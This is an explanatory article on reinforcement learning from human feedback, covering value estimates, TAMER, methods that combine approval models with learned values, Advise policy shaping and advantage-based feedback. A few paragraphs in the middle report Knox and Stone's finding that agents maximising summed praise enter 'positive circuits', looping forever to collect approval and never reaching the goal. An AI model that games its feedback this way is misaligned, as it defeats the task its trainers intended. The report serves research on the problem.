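# Predicting a human teacher's approval alongside a learning agent's value estimates

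## Values, approval and the two-route example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer of a task attaches to events, such as points in a video game or a penalty for each second a robot wastes. As it learns, the agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to, both immediately and later. A teacher is any person who gives the agent feedback on its actions, for instance by pressing a button for "good" or "bad", or by picking the better of two recordings. Some systems also learn an approval model, a function that predicts the feedback a teacher would give to an action in a given situation.

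An agent with both kinds of estimate has two scores for every action, one predicting future reward and one predicting a person's approval. The scores often agree because people tend to approve of what works. How closely they agree, and where they differ, depends on what each score measures.

### Return and the two routes

A state is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as its position on a map. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to a new state and a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which can give each state either a fixed action or a set of probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects over a course of behaviour.

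An agent has to walk from a start to a goal. A short route takes 4 steps, but the second and third run beside a drop. A long route takes 8 steps and keeps well away from the drop. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, 10 for reaching the goal and −100 for a fall. It chooses a route at the start and cannot turn back. If it never slips, its total reward is 6 on the short route and 2 on the long one.

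| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 8 |
| Steps beside the drop | second and third | none |
| Total step cost | −4 | −8 |
| Payment at the goal | +10 | +10 |
| Return without slipping | 6 | 2 |

The 100 for a fall plays no part yet, though it would on slippery ground.

Many tasks also discount later reward. The designer sets a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power k. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect on a column of five cells where the agent moves up or down and earns 1 for entering the bottom cell. With γ at 0, only the last move before the goal has any value. With γ at 1, a detour doesn't reduce the return as long as the agent still reaches the goal, so the values may not favor either direction. With γ at 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value. The two-route example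 has no discounting (γ is 1), but the penalty of 1 per step favors routes with fewer steps.

### Value estimates

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Both are averages over any randomness in the policy and the environment. An asterisk, as in V\* and Q\*, marks the values under the best possible policy. At the start of the two routes, Q\* is 6 for the short one and 2 for the long one. After one step along the short route, V\* is 7, because the agent has already taken one of the four penalties, and after two more steps it is 9.

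Such values can be computed or learned, and the difference matters for any study that compares them with human judgements. Someone with a complete model of the task, meaning where every action leads and what reward it gives, can compute them. In the example, they would work backwards from the goal to get 9 before the last step, 8 before the second-to-last, and so on down to 6. An agent without a model has to learn the values from experience. It could walk a whole route, note the return and average over many walks. With temporal-difference learning, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the agent can instead update its estimates after every step, using its current estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the return.

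The best-known version, Q-learning, changes the estimate after each step like this:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η × (r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. If the agent tries every action in every state often enough, and η shrinks at a suitable pace, the estimates in a small task of this kind converge to Q\*.

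The estimates can be badly wrong before they settle. Suppose they all start at 0 and η is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. On its first trip along the short route, the agent learns that the last step is worth 9, but its estimate for the first step drops to −1 because it has only seen a reward of −1 there. On the second trip, the high value reaches the third step, while the estimate for the first step falls to −2. That estimate falls to −3 on the third trip and jumps to 6 on the fourth. On the long route, the estimate for the first step takes eight trips to settle at 2, and after the seventh it is −7.

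A value also always depends on a policy, so two agents in the same world can learn different values. The standard illustration is cliff walking, a task on a grid with a cliff along one edge. The two-route example is a simpler task of the same kind. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by taking a random one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts two learners on this task. Q-learning evaluates the policy that never explores, so it learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off while learning. SARSA, a close variant, updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. Its estimates therefore account for occasional random steps over the edge, and it learns a path farther from the cliff. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*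 (2023) reports the same difference in simulations where the agent took a random action on 30% of steps. No teacher was involved, and both agents learned from the same rewards. A teacher's preference for the safer path therefore does not by itself show that the teacher cares about something the rewards leave out.

### Advantage and regret

Often the useful number is a comparison. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) minus V(s): how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that state. If the agent tosses a coin at the start, V is 4, halfway between 6 and 2, so the short route has an advantage of +2 and the long route −2. Now let the agent learn to take the short route every time. V at the start rises to 6, the advantage of the short route shrinks to 0, and that of the long route falls to −4, although the routes themselves have not changed at all. (One influential model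 of human feedback, which equates a teacher's signal with the advantage, rests on this property.)

Regret instead measures how far behaviour falls short of a fixed standard, the best the agent could have done from the same states. For one action, regret is V\*(s) minus Q\*(s,a), and for a longer stretch of behaviour it is the sum of these shortfalls. The short route has a regret of 0 and the long route a regret of 4, all of which arises at the first step. The agent cannot turn back once it is on the long route, so each later step is the best one available, and a judge who saw only the second half of the walk would find a regret of 0.

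### What a teacher's signal measures

In evaluative feedback, the teacher rates how good an agent's action or piece of behaviour was, without saying what it should do instead. This requires little of the teacher. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the teacher to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. The difficulty for the agent is that a "+1" alone can mean several things.

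One reading treats the teacher's approval as reward. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pilarski and others in which a human trainer's button presses counted as rewards of +0.5 or −0.5. The agent learned useful policies when the trainer was consistent and worse ones when the trainer was not. But people who judge an action rarely consider only its immediate effect. A chess teacher who winces at a move has usually seen what will happen three moves later. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a study of interactive learning for robot arms, distinguishes evaluative feedback from a reward function because the feedback already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, which the teacher can judge from knowledge of the task. On this reading, approval is more like an action value (Q) than a reward (r).

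The two-route example shows what happens when an agent confuses values with rewards. Suppose a teacher scores each step by its value. The steps of the short route then get 6, 7, 8 and 9, and those of the long route get 2, 3 and so on up to 9. An agent that mistakes these scores for rewards will add them up, get 30 for the short route and 44 for the long one, and learn to take the long route. In the opposite mistake, the teacher scores each step by its reward alone, and the agent picks the action with the highest score. The first step of either route then gets −1, so the agent can't tell which route is better.

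There is some experimental evidence for the second mistake. TAMER, a method by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the teacher's signal and then takes the action it predicts the teacher will score highest, without looking further ahead. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compares it with two other learners on a 10-by-10 grid, using three forms of simulated feedback. TAMER did poorly when the feedback was plain reward and had difficulty when it was advantage, while the other two maximised reward in all three settings. This shows how much performance depends on interpreting the signal correctly, but the teachers were simulated, so it doesn't show which interpretation fits people.

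Researchers who treat the teacher's signal in TAMER as a value can still disagree about which policy's value it is. Zhang and colleagues take it to be roughly the Q of a policy the teacher has in mind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a sample of the optimal action-value function, Q\*. The two descriptions match only if the policy the teacher has in mind also earns the most reward, which is what one would want to find out.

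A trainer's habits and instructions also affect the signal. Zhang and colleagues report that some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others punish more. They also report that experimenters could change what a trainer's silence meant by giving the trainer different instructions about it.

### Preferences and the logistic rule

A preference is a teacher's choice of the better of two pieces of behaviour. The teacher doesn't have to keep a scale of scores consistent over time, and Kaufmann and colleagues judge comparisons generally easier to give than ratings. Each answer carries little information, though, since it shows which behaviour the teacher prefers but not by how much. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known set-up by Christiano and others in which teachers chose between clips of one to two seconds.

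To get from values to preferences one needs a rule that allows for inconsistency, since a teacher who sees the same pair twice may answer differently. The usual choice is the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B)) / T))

Here v is the worth of each piece of behaviour and T, the temperature, sets how noisy the choice is. The formula extends to any number of options as the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/T). Reinforcement learning uses this rule for an agent's exploration, but applying it to a teacher is a hypothesis about how people choose.

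The value v is 6 for the short route and 2 for the other. (For a complete route with no element of chance, the return equals the value of setting out on it, so either can go into the rule.) At a temperature T of 1, the difference of 4 gives a probability of about 0.98 that the teacher prefers the short route, or odds of about 55 to 1. At a temperature of 4 the probability falls to 0.73, and it approaches 0.5 as T grows. Adding a bonus of 50 to both routes would change nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between their values. But if every reward were multiplied by ten, the temperature would also have to be ten times as high to describe the same teacher, so a temperature means little without its reward scale.

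The rule's predictions also depend on how accurate the values are. After three trips along each route, the learning agent from the earlier example estimates both values at −3, so the rule gives a probability of 0.5. After one more trip along each, the estimates are 6 and −4, and the probability rises above 0.9999. The true values give 0.98, and the teacher is the same throughout. The agent's inexperience may therefore explain a poor prediction made from learned values, but not one made from computed values.

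No temperature can raise the probability of choosing the long route above one half. Noise can make the rule's teacher less reliable but cannot reverse that teacher's preference, so it cannot account for someone who picks the long route eight times out of ten. That person may believe something different about where the routes lead, or may be judging by something other than reward. What an option is worth to a teacher need not come from a reward function. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a true reward function may not exist where people can judge the result only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, as with matters of taste.

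The remaining question is when a rule of this kind, applied to an agent's value estimates, predicts what human teachers will approve of.

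## Learning an approval model and combining it with the agent's values

A program can predict a teacher's approval without estimating values. It collects the teacher's feedback on the agent's actions and fits a function to it, as an engineer fits a spam filter to messages that people have marked. Researchers usually call this approval model H, for human, and write H(s,a) for the feedback it predicts when the agent takes action a in state s. If the agent also learns value estimates Q(s,a) from rewards, its designer has to decide which score the agent follows when H and Q favour different actions.

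### How TAMER learns from a teacher

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", is the best-known method for learning H. In the version Knox and Stone describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), the teacher watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program turns each press into a positive or negative number, h. The agent does not learn from the task's own reward.

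After each signal, the agent compares h with the feedback its model predicted and shifts the model a little to shrink the error. In the simplest case H(s,a) is a weighted sum of features f, numbers that describe the state and action, and the update to the weights w is

w ← w + η × (h − w·f) × f

This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples. Unlike the Q-learning update, this update contains no estimate for the next state. When the teacher does nothing, the 2009 algorithm skips the update, because the teacher may have looked away or may have stopped because they were satisfied with the result. The agent takes the action with the highest H in its current state.

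This works as long as H ranks the actions in the same order as the teacher would, even if its predictions are inaccurate. The agent also usually doesn't need random exploration. If it keeps taking a bad action, the teacher keeps disapproving until the predicted approval for that action drops below that of another, which the agent then tries. But Knox and Stone note that without random exploration, the agent may never try actions that the teacher doesn't know about or can't judge.

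Suppose a teacher in the two-route example thinks the drop is too risky and presses "good" when the agent sets out on the long route and "bad" when it sets out on the short one. H soon approaches +1 for the long route and −1 for the short one, and the agent takes the long route, even though Q\* is 2 for that route and 6 for the short one. The agent has learned only which first step the teacher approves of, and nothing about slipping or the penalty of 100 for a fall.

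### Matching a late signal to an action

People take time to react. Knox and Stone concluded from experience and from studies of response times that a teacher can label individual actions when they are several seconds apart, but not when the agent acts several times a second. In Mountain Car, one of their tasks, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one of them. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time the teacher presses a key, the agent has already taken a few more actions.

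TAMER handles this by spreading each signal over recent actions. The designer assumes a probability distribution for the teacher's delay, and the credit an action receives is the probability that the teacher was reacting to it. If p is the density of that distribution, an action that began t₁ seconds before the key press and ended t₀ seconds before it receives

credit = ∫ p(x) dx, taken from t₀ to t₁

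For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier, too recently for anyone to have reacted to it. The previous action overlaps the 0.4-second window for 0.1 seconds and gets 0.25 of the credit. The two actions before that lie wholly inside the window and get 0.375 each. The 2009 algorithm averages the features of these actions, weighted by their credit, and makes one update with the result. Some credit inevitably goes to the wrong action, so punishing one bad move also slightly lowers the predicted approval of the actions near it.

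Deep TAMER, a later version, replaces the weighted sum with a deep neural network. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agent gathers the recent states and actions that a signal might refer to, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between H and the signal for each. The agent also stores these examples and regularly retrains on a random batch of them, which stabilises learning and gets more use out of each key press.

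In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. All were told to aim for the task's own score. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game. Published methods that learned from the game's score cleared five lines or fewer at that stage, but several kept improving for much longer, and the two best cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games. Most of the teachers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better.

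### Why TAMER does not look ahead

TAMER's agent considers only its next action, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and Stone rely on the teacher to look ahead, because the teacher's approval already accounts for later consequences.

Other researchers had treated human feedback as reward and let the agent look further ahead. Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed this work in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and noticed that all of it discounted later feedback heavily. Most studies used a discount factor γ between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas designers of ordinary tasks rarely go below 0.9. One study used 0.99, but with steps of 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second away received only about 13% of its full weight.

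People praise more than they punish, which was a good reason for the heavy discounting, though nobody had identified it. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 teachers gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone went back to their own records of 46 people who had trained Tetris or Mountain Car agents and found that 45 had given more positive than negative feedback in total, while the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris teachers gave mostly praise even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

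This habit causes trouble when an agent adds up the feedback. Suppose a teacher gives +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step away from it. One step short of the goal, the agent can finish and collect 1, which ends the episode (one attempt at the task) and the feedback. It can also step back and forth forever, gaining 0.5 on each round trip. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the loop is worth about 25, so an agent that maximises the sum of predicted approval never finishes. With γ at 0.7, the loop is worth only about 0.4, and the agent goes to the goal. With γ at 1, the loop's value is infinite, so no amount of praise for reaching the goal can exceed it.

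They first looked for these loops in 19 approval models that people had already trained on Mountain Car. Each model served as the reward function for an agent that learned its own values. All 19 models led to the worst possible score with γ at 1, and 18 did with γ at 0.99. Agents that did worse at the task generally collected more predicted approval. However, the teachers had been training a TAMER agent and might have behaved differently with one that looked ahead.

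In the next experiment, 42 online workers provided usable sessions training the forward-looking agent directly. The task was a grid of 30 cells in which the shortest path to the goal took 19 moves. The VI-TAMER algorithm learned a model of each worker's feedback, H, treated H as the reward and computed values from it, using a known map of where every move led. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and agents did worse as γ rose. The researchers then searched the learned models for loops of moves with a positive total reward and found at least one in 35 of the 42. Stricter teachers did better when γ was high, and at least one said he had adapted on purpose because he found that only the punishment key worked with γ at 0.9.

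A small change to the task removed most of the problem. In a version with 107 people, the agent returned straight to the start when it reached the goal, and later feedback still counted, so finishing no longer cut it off from future praise. Success rates were then similar for every γ below 1, and looking ahead had advantages. Of 19 agents successfully trained with γ at 0.99, 18 could find the goal from all ten test cells off their usual path, and nine found a way round when the experimenters blocked that path. Only one of the 14 agents trained with γ at 0.9 found a way round, and none of those trained with a lower γ did.

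VI-TAMER could update the value of every cell about 40 times per move, which isn't feasible in a large task. Knox and Stone also tested an agent that mostly updated cells near its current position. Praise raised the agent's value estimates for cells it had already visited, so it tended to stay near them. The median agent of this kind took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

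These results make a short horizon a sensible default for a task that ends at its goal. Some researchers have since proposed a similar restriction on the horizon to keep agents from gaming their rewards. The results are also strong evidence against simply substituting ordinary human praise for a reward function. They don't establish that a teacher's signal is always an action value, since a teacher who praised only arrival at the goal would suit an agent that looks ahead but would be of little use to TAMER.

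### Adding H to learned values

The approval model H gives an agent a quick start, while learning from reward can lead to better performance in the long run. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried eight ways of combining the two, an approach they called TAMER+RL. A person first trains H, which then guides the agent as it learns its value estimates, Q, from the task's rewards, and only those rewards define success.

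Four of the methods worked well enough for further study. Each has a weight β that sets how much H matters, and they can give different answers from the same inputs. Suppose H is +1 for every step of the long route and −1 for every step of the short one, β is 1, and the agent has learned accurate values.

| Method | Where H enters | Final scores, short and long | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Added to the reward at every step | 2 and 10 | Long |
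| Q augmentation | Added to Q in choosing actions and in updating Q | 6 and 2 | Short |
| Action biasing | Added to Q in choosing actions only | 5 and 3 | Short |
| Control sharing | Chooses alone, with probability β | −1 and +1 | Long |

Reward shaping adds H once per step, so the long route gains 8 and the short route loses 4. Even if the teacher approved equally of every step on both routes, both would total 10, because the long route has more steps to approve of. This is a milder form of the problem with positive circuits.

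With Q augmentation, the update compares the sum of Q and βH with the rewards the agent receives. Learning therefore moves the sum towards the true values, and Q shifts to cancel H out. In a small task, H ends up as little more than an initial guess. Action biasing keeps H out of the Q update and adds βH only when the agent chooses an action, so predicted approval can change the choice when the Q values are close. In this example, the agent would take the long route if β were above 2. With control sharing, whenever H is used to choose the action, the agent does what the teacher would approve of, even if this loses many more points than the 4 in this example.

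In the experiments, β shrank after every episode, except under Q augmentation. The 2010 study multiplied it by 0.98 each time. If β started at 10, the agent would take the long route for 80 episodes under action biasing and the short one after that.

That study used Mountain Car. The agent learned its values with SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that uses each new piece of evidence to update the values of many earlier steps. Knox and Stone tested two versions of H, one trained by a typical human teacher and the other by the best of 19. Over 500 episodes, action biasing collected the most reward with both versions, and control sharing came next. The results somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because Knox and Stone reported each one at the best of several settings.

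Two of the less successful methods are informative. One gave the learner H's prediction as an extra input and did worse than SARSA(λ) with no human help. The other took the highest H in each state as a measure of how good that state was, and it had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that feedback mostly tells the agent which action is better in a given state, and says little about which states are better to be in. The teachers may also have adapted to TAMER, which never compares states. (COACH, a later method, takes up a related idea by treating feedback as the advantage.)

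They also found that H works badly with optimistic starting values. SARSA(λ) on its own did best when all its estimates started too high, which encourages an agent to try everything because each trial lowers the estimate of the action tried. H steers the agent towards approved actions, so their estimates fall first and the untried, disapproved actions start to look better. With H added, the agent nearly always did better if the estimates started low.

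In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the comparison on Mountain Car and on cart pole, where the agent balances a pole by moving the cart beneath it. The agent again learned its values, and one of the researchers was the teacher for cart pole. Action biasing and control sharing outperformed both SARSA(λ) alone and H alone on both tasks. Reward shaping, which other researchers had suggested most often, made no significant difference on cart pole even at its best setting. Across the four methods, H helped most when it directly influenced the choice of action and least when it altered the updates to Q.

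Teachers in these studies were trying to raise the task's score, so a conflict between H and Q usually meant that one of them was mistaken. Letting β fade makes sense in that case, since Q improves with experience and H doesn't. It makes less sense when a teacher prefers the long route for reasons the reward leaves out, because the agent follows that preference for 80 episodes and then stops, even though no one has decided that the teacher was wrong.

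### When a teacher steps in during learning

The teacher in those comparisons had finished before the agent started learning from rewards. Knox and Stone also built a version in which a person can step in at any time. The difficulty is that H is most trustworthy where the person has recently given feedback and may be little more than a guess elsewhere, so a single β for the whole task won't do. They make β depend on the situation:

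β = c × (e·f) / (sum of the entries of f)

Here f holds the features of the current situation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, e records how recently the teacher was training the agent when each feature was active, and c is the largest weight allowed. The fraction may be about 0.9 where training has been recent and thorough, and 0.05 where the teacher has hardly trained the agent. The entries of e rise during training and decay afterwards, so the agent's choices gradually depend more on Q again.

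One of the researchers was again the teacher, and each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance. Both action biasing and control sharing collected more reward than SARSA(λ) alone. Training also helped when it began late. In three of four comparisons, agents that had learned from rewards for 20 or 25 episodes before training began did better than agents trained from the start, and in the fourth they did about equally well.

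The person could instead take over the controls and demonstrate. Knox and Stone (2011), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, point out that demonstration is all or nothing, because either the person or the agent chooses the action at any moment. Graded approval can change the agent's choice when its value estimates for the actions are close, without changing it when one action is clearly better. A demonstrator may also never visit the states that the agent reaches, whereas a teacher who gives feedback watches the agent in those states.

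Sridharan, whose work the 2012 paper describes, gave H more weight the more it agreed with Q on the best action. This limits the damage a poor teacher can do, but it also reduces the teacher's influence when H could have given the agent information that Q lacked.

### Two networks and two weights

DQN-TAMER applies action biasing to deep neural networks. One network learns Q from rewards using DQN, a form of Q-learning for such networks, and a separate network learns H by Deep TAMER. Arakawa and colleagues have the agent choose the action with the highest

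α_q × Q(s,a) + α_h × H(s,a)

The method reduces to ordinary DQN when α_h is 0 and to Deep TAMER when α_q is 0. Both weights start at 1, and the program multiplies α_h by 0.9999 after every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps.

Q and H can have unequal influence even when their weights are equal, because Q is in units of reward and H is in units of feedback. Suppose the short route has a value of 6 and predicted feedback of −1, while the long route has a value of 2 and predicted feedback of +1. The agent then takes the short route from the beginning. Dividing every reward by ten doesn't change the task, but the values become 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent takes the long route until α_h drops below 0.2, roughly 16,000 steps later. The designer therefore has to consider the reward scale when choosing the weights.

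Arakawa and colleagues tested how such an agent performs with an unreliable teacher. Apart from one demonstration, their teachers were simulated. In an 8-by-8 maze, a program gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The feedback could arrive up to two steps late or not at all, and in some runs it stopped permanently after 30 episodes. An agent that only added feedback to its reward did better than plain DQN when feedback was immediate, but not when it was delayed. Deep TAMER stopped improving once the feedback ended. DQN-TAMER did best in both the maze and a task where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. It did so because Q could keep improving after the feedback ended.

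The program measured distance as if there were no walls. When the agent has to move away from the goal to get around a wall, the simulated teacher punishes a necessary step, and H and Q rank different actions highest. As α_h shrinks, Q comes to determine which action the agent takes. That was the right outcome here, because the reward already defined the goal and the feedback was only a rough guide to it.

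In the demonstration, a camera filmed a person's face while a small robot car moved through a physical maze. A classifier scored happy expressions as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1, and it got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The car still learned to navigate the maze, but this was not a controlled comparison.

### Labels as evidence about the best action

All of these methods need someone to choose how much approval counts relative to reward. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, replaces that choice with an estimate of how reliable the teacher is. It treats a label of "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether the action is optimal. Its algorithm, Advise, assumes that the teacher knows whether the action is optimal, but that each label has only a probability C of being consistent with that knowledge.

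The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^r × (1−C)^w. If it isn't, C and 1−C change places. Assume that before any feedback the two possibilities are equally likely, and write D for r − w. Then

P(action is optimal) = C^D / (C^D + (1−C)^D)

With C at 0.8 and D at 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Only the difference between the counts matters, so 12 "right" labels and 10 "wrong" ones also give 0.94. If C is 0.5, the labels are noise and the result is always 0.5. If C is below 0.5, the agent treats praise as a sign that the action is bad.

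The agent also has its own probabilities for the actions, based on what it has learned from rewards. Griffith and colleagues obtain them from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q and uses these distributions to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence if they are independent.

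Suppose the agent's experience gives the short route a probability of 0.9 and the long route 0.1. The teacher has labelled the long route "right" twice and has never commented on the short one. The labels give the long route a probability of 0.94. The short route has no labels, so D is 0 and its probability is 0.5. Multiplying the two probabilities for each route gives 0.094 for the long route and 0.45 for the short one. After rescaling, the labels have raised the long route's probability from 0.1 to 0.17, but the short route is still more likely.

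In their experiments, however, Griffith and colleagues also assume that the teacher has exactly one optimal action in mind for each state. Praise for the long route is then also evidence against the short one. The score from the labels becomes C^D × (1−C)^E, where E is the sum of D over all the other actions. The long route gets 0.8² = 0.64 and the short route 0.2² = 0.04, which rescale to 0.94 and 0.06. Multiplying these by the agent's own probabilities and rescaling gives the long route 0.64, so the same two labels now outweigh the agent's values.

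This method doesn't need a decaying weight, because the balance shifts with the evidence. Under the one-action assumption, each "right" label for the long route multiplies its odds by 4. If the agent's values favour the short route by 55 to 1, as the logistic rule gave earlier, it takes three labels to overturn them, since two give only 16 to 1 for the long route and three give 64 to 1. In TAMER, by contrast, a hundred signals of +1 for an action only bring H to +1.

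Counting labels this way assumes that each one is a separate piece of evidence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues acknowledge in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. The problem is worse with a teacher who dislikes the drop. This teacher will call the long route "right" every time, and Advise will treat ten such labels as near-certain proof that the route is optimal, although the teacher has only repeated one preference. The algorithm cannot represent a teacher who understands the reward but wants something else.

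Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games, Pac-Man and Frogger. The agent learned its values, and a simulated teacher gave feedback based on a person's list of optimal actions. On a scale where 0 is learning without a teacher and 1 is the best possible result, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger with perfect and constant feedback, while action biasing scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher commented on half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, action biasing scored higher in Pac-Man (0.25 against 0.13) and Advise scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09). The clearest difference was in the worst results across all eight tests, where Advise never fell below −0.01 but control sharing once dropped to −2.87. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers added a small penalty to all but one, so the tests suited the assumption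 that each state has one best action.

In a shorter version of the paper, Griffith and colleagues tested the methods on a larger Frogger board without retuning anything. Advise did about as well as before, and the other methods hardly helped. They also tested Advise with wrong values of C. When the true C was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it mostly ignored the teacher. Assuming a C of 1 slightly sped up learning in these games, but it is risky in general because the formula then treats a single uncontradicted label as certain, and no amount of experience can outweigh it.

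A NeurIPS reviewer, in comments published with the paper, objected that counting labels converts them to values after all. That's true in the sense that D is a number attached to an action. But Advise never adds D to the reward or sums it along a route, so an agent can't build up a high score by going in circles to collect approval. In the same experiments, reward shaping could trap the Frogger agent in endless loops when feedback was imperfect, and the researchers had to keep the feedback reward small to prevent this.

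Advise keeps a separate count for every state and action, which isn't practical in a large task. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a neural network to estimate from the labels whether an action is optimal, so feedback in one state carries over to similar ones. In simulated experiments, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### Human teachers in Pac-Man

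Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers then gave each person's labels to a fresh agent, which learned its own values by Q-learning over 1,000 games and combined them with the labels, using C = 0.7. For comparison, a simulated teacher (the "oracle") labelled the same recordings. The oracle had learned one policy that always won, and it approved of actions that matched that policy and disapproved of those that didn't.

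The people were better teachers than the oracle, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The figures below are average scores over the 1,000 games, so they mainly reflect how quickly the agent learned.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, with open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |

Cederborg and colleagues examined the labels and found that the oracle had labelled moves as bad even when they led to a win by a different route from its own. The human teachers accepted several good strategies. The study used the formula that treats each action separately, so approval of one winning move didn't count against another. The result reflects the weakness of this oracle as much as the strength of the teachers, and an oracle that recognised every winning move would have been a harder test.

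Labels had limited influence on these agents. Q-learning picked actions by the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 1.5, so a gap of about 1.3 points in Q between two actions cancels one "right" label on one and one "wrong" label on the other. A win was worth 500 points. The teacher's opinion could therefore guide the agent while the agent's Q estimates were still close together, but would have little effect against a large difference learned from experience.

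People gave no label about 30% of the time, and the agent learned faster when it treated silence as approval. This held even when the researchers had told the teachers that Pac-Man would treat silence as criticism. People may tend to stay silent when they are content. The recordings themselves could also explain the result, because most of the recorded actions were better than random ones. Without any teacher, an agent that treated every recorded action as good did better than one that treated them all as bad.

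## Predicting feedback on single actions from the advantage

TAMER and Advise both treat a teacher's signal as a judgment of the action alone, so a consistent teacher should react the same way whenever the agent repeats an action in the same state. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argued that people instead compare an action with how the agent usually behaves. They model that comparison as the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). In their model, an action gets praise if it is better than the agent's usual behavior and criticism if it is worse. The feedback is policy-dependent because V depends on the agent's policy, so the same action can get praise early in training and criticism later.

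Earlier studies found that teachers often give less feedback as training goes on. That fits the idea that feedback depends on the advantage, but the teachers may simply have been tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the action stayed the same and only the agent's earlier behaviour differed.

### The same step after different behaviour

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without entering any green cells. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

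After each step, the teacher set a slider between −50 and 50. Its marked points ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through doing nothing, to praise and treats. The researchers had programmed each dog's three walks in advance, so the feedback did not affect them. They compared the ratings for the first step of the third walk, on which every dog took the alright route.

| Dog's first two walks | Advantage of the step | Mean rating | Median rating |
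|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, teachers mildly praised the step if the dog had been bad before and criticized it otherwise. Ratings were significantly higher for the formerly bad dog than for either of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report the number of teachers, and ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in every group. Still, teachers who judged only the step would have had no reason to rate it differently across groups, so this is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy.

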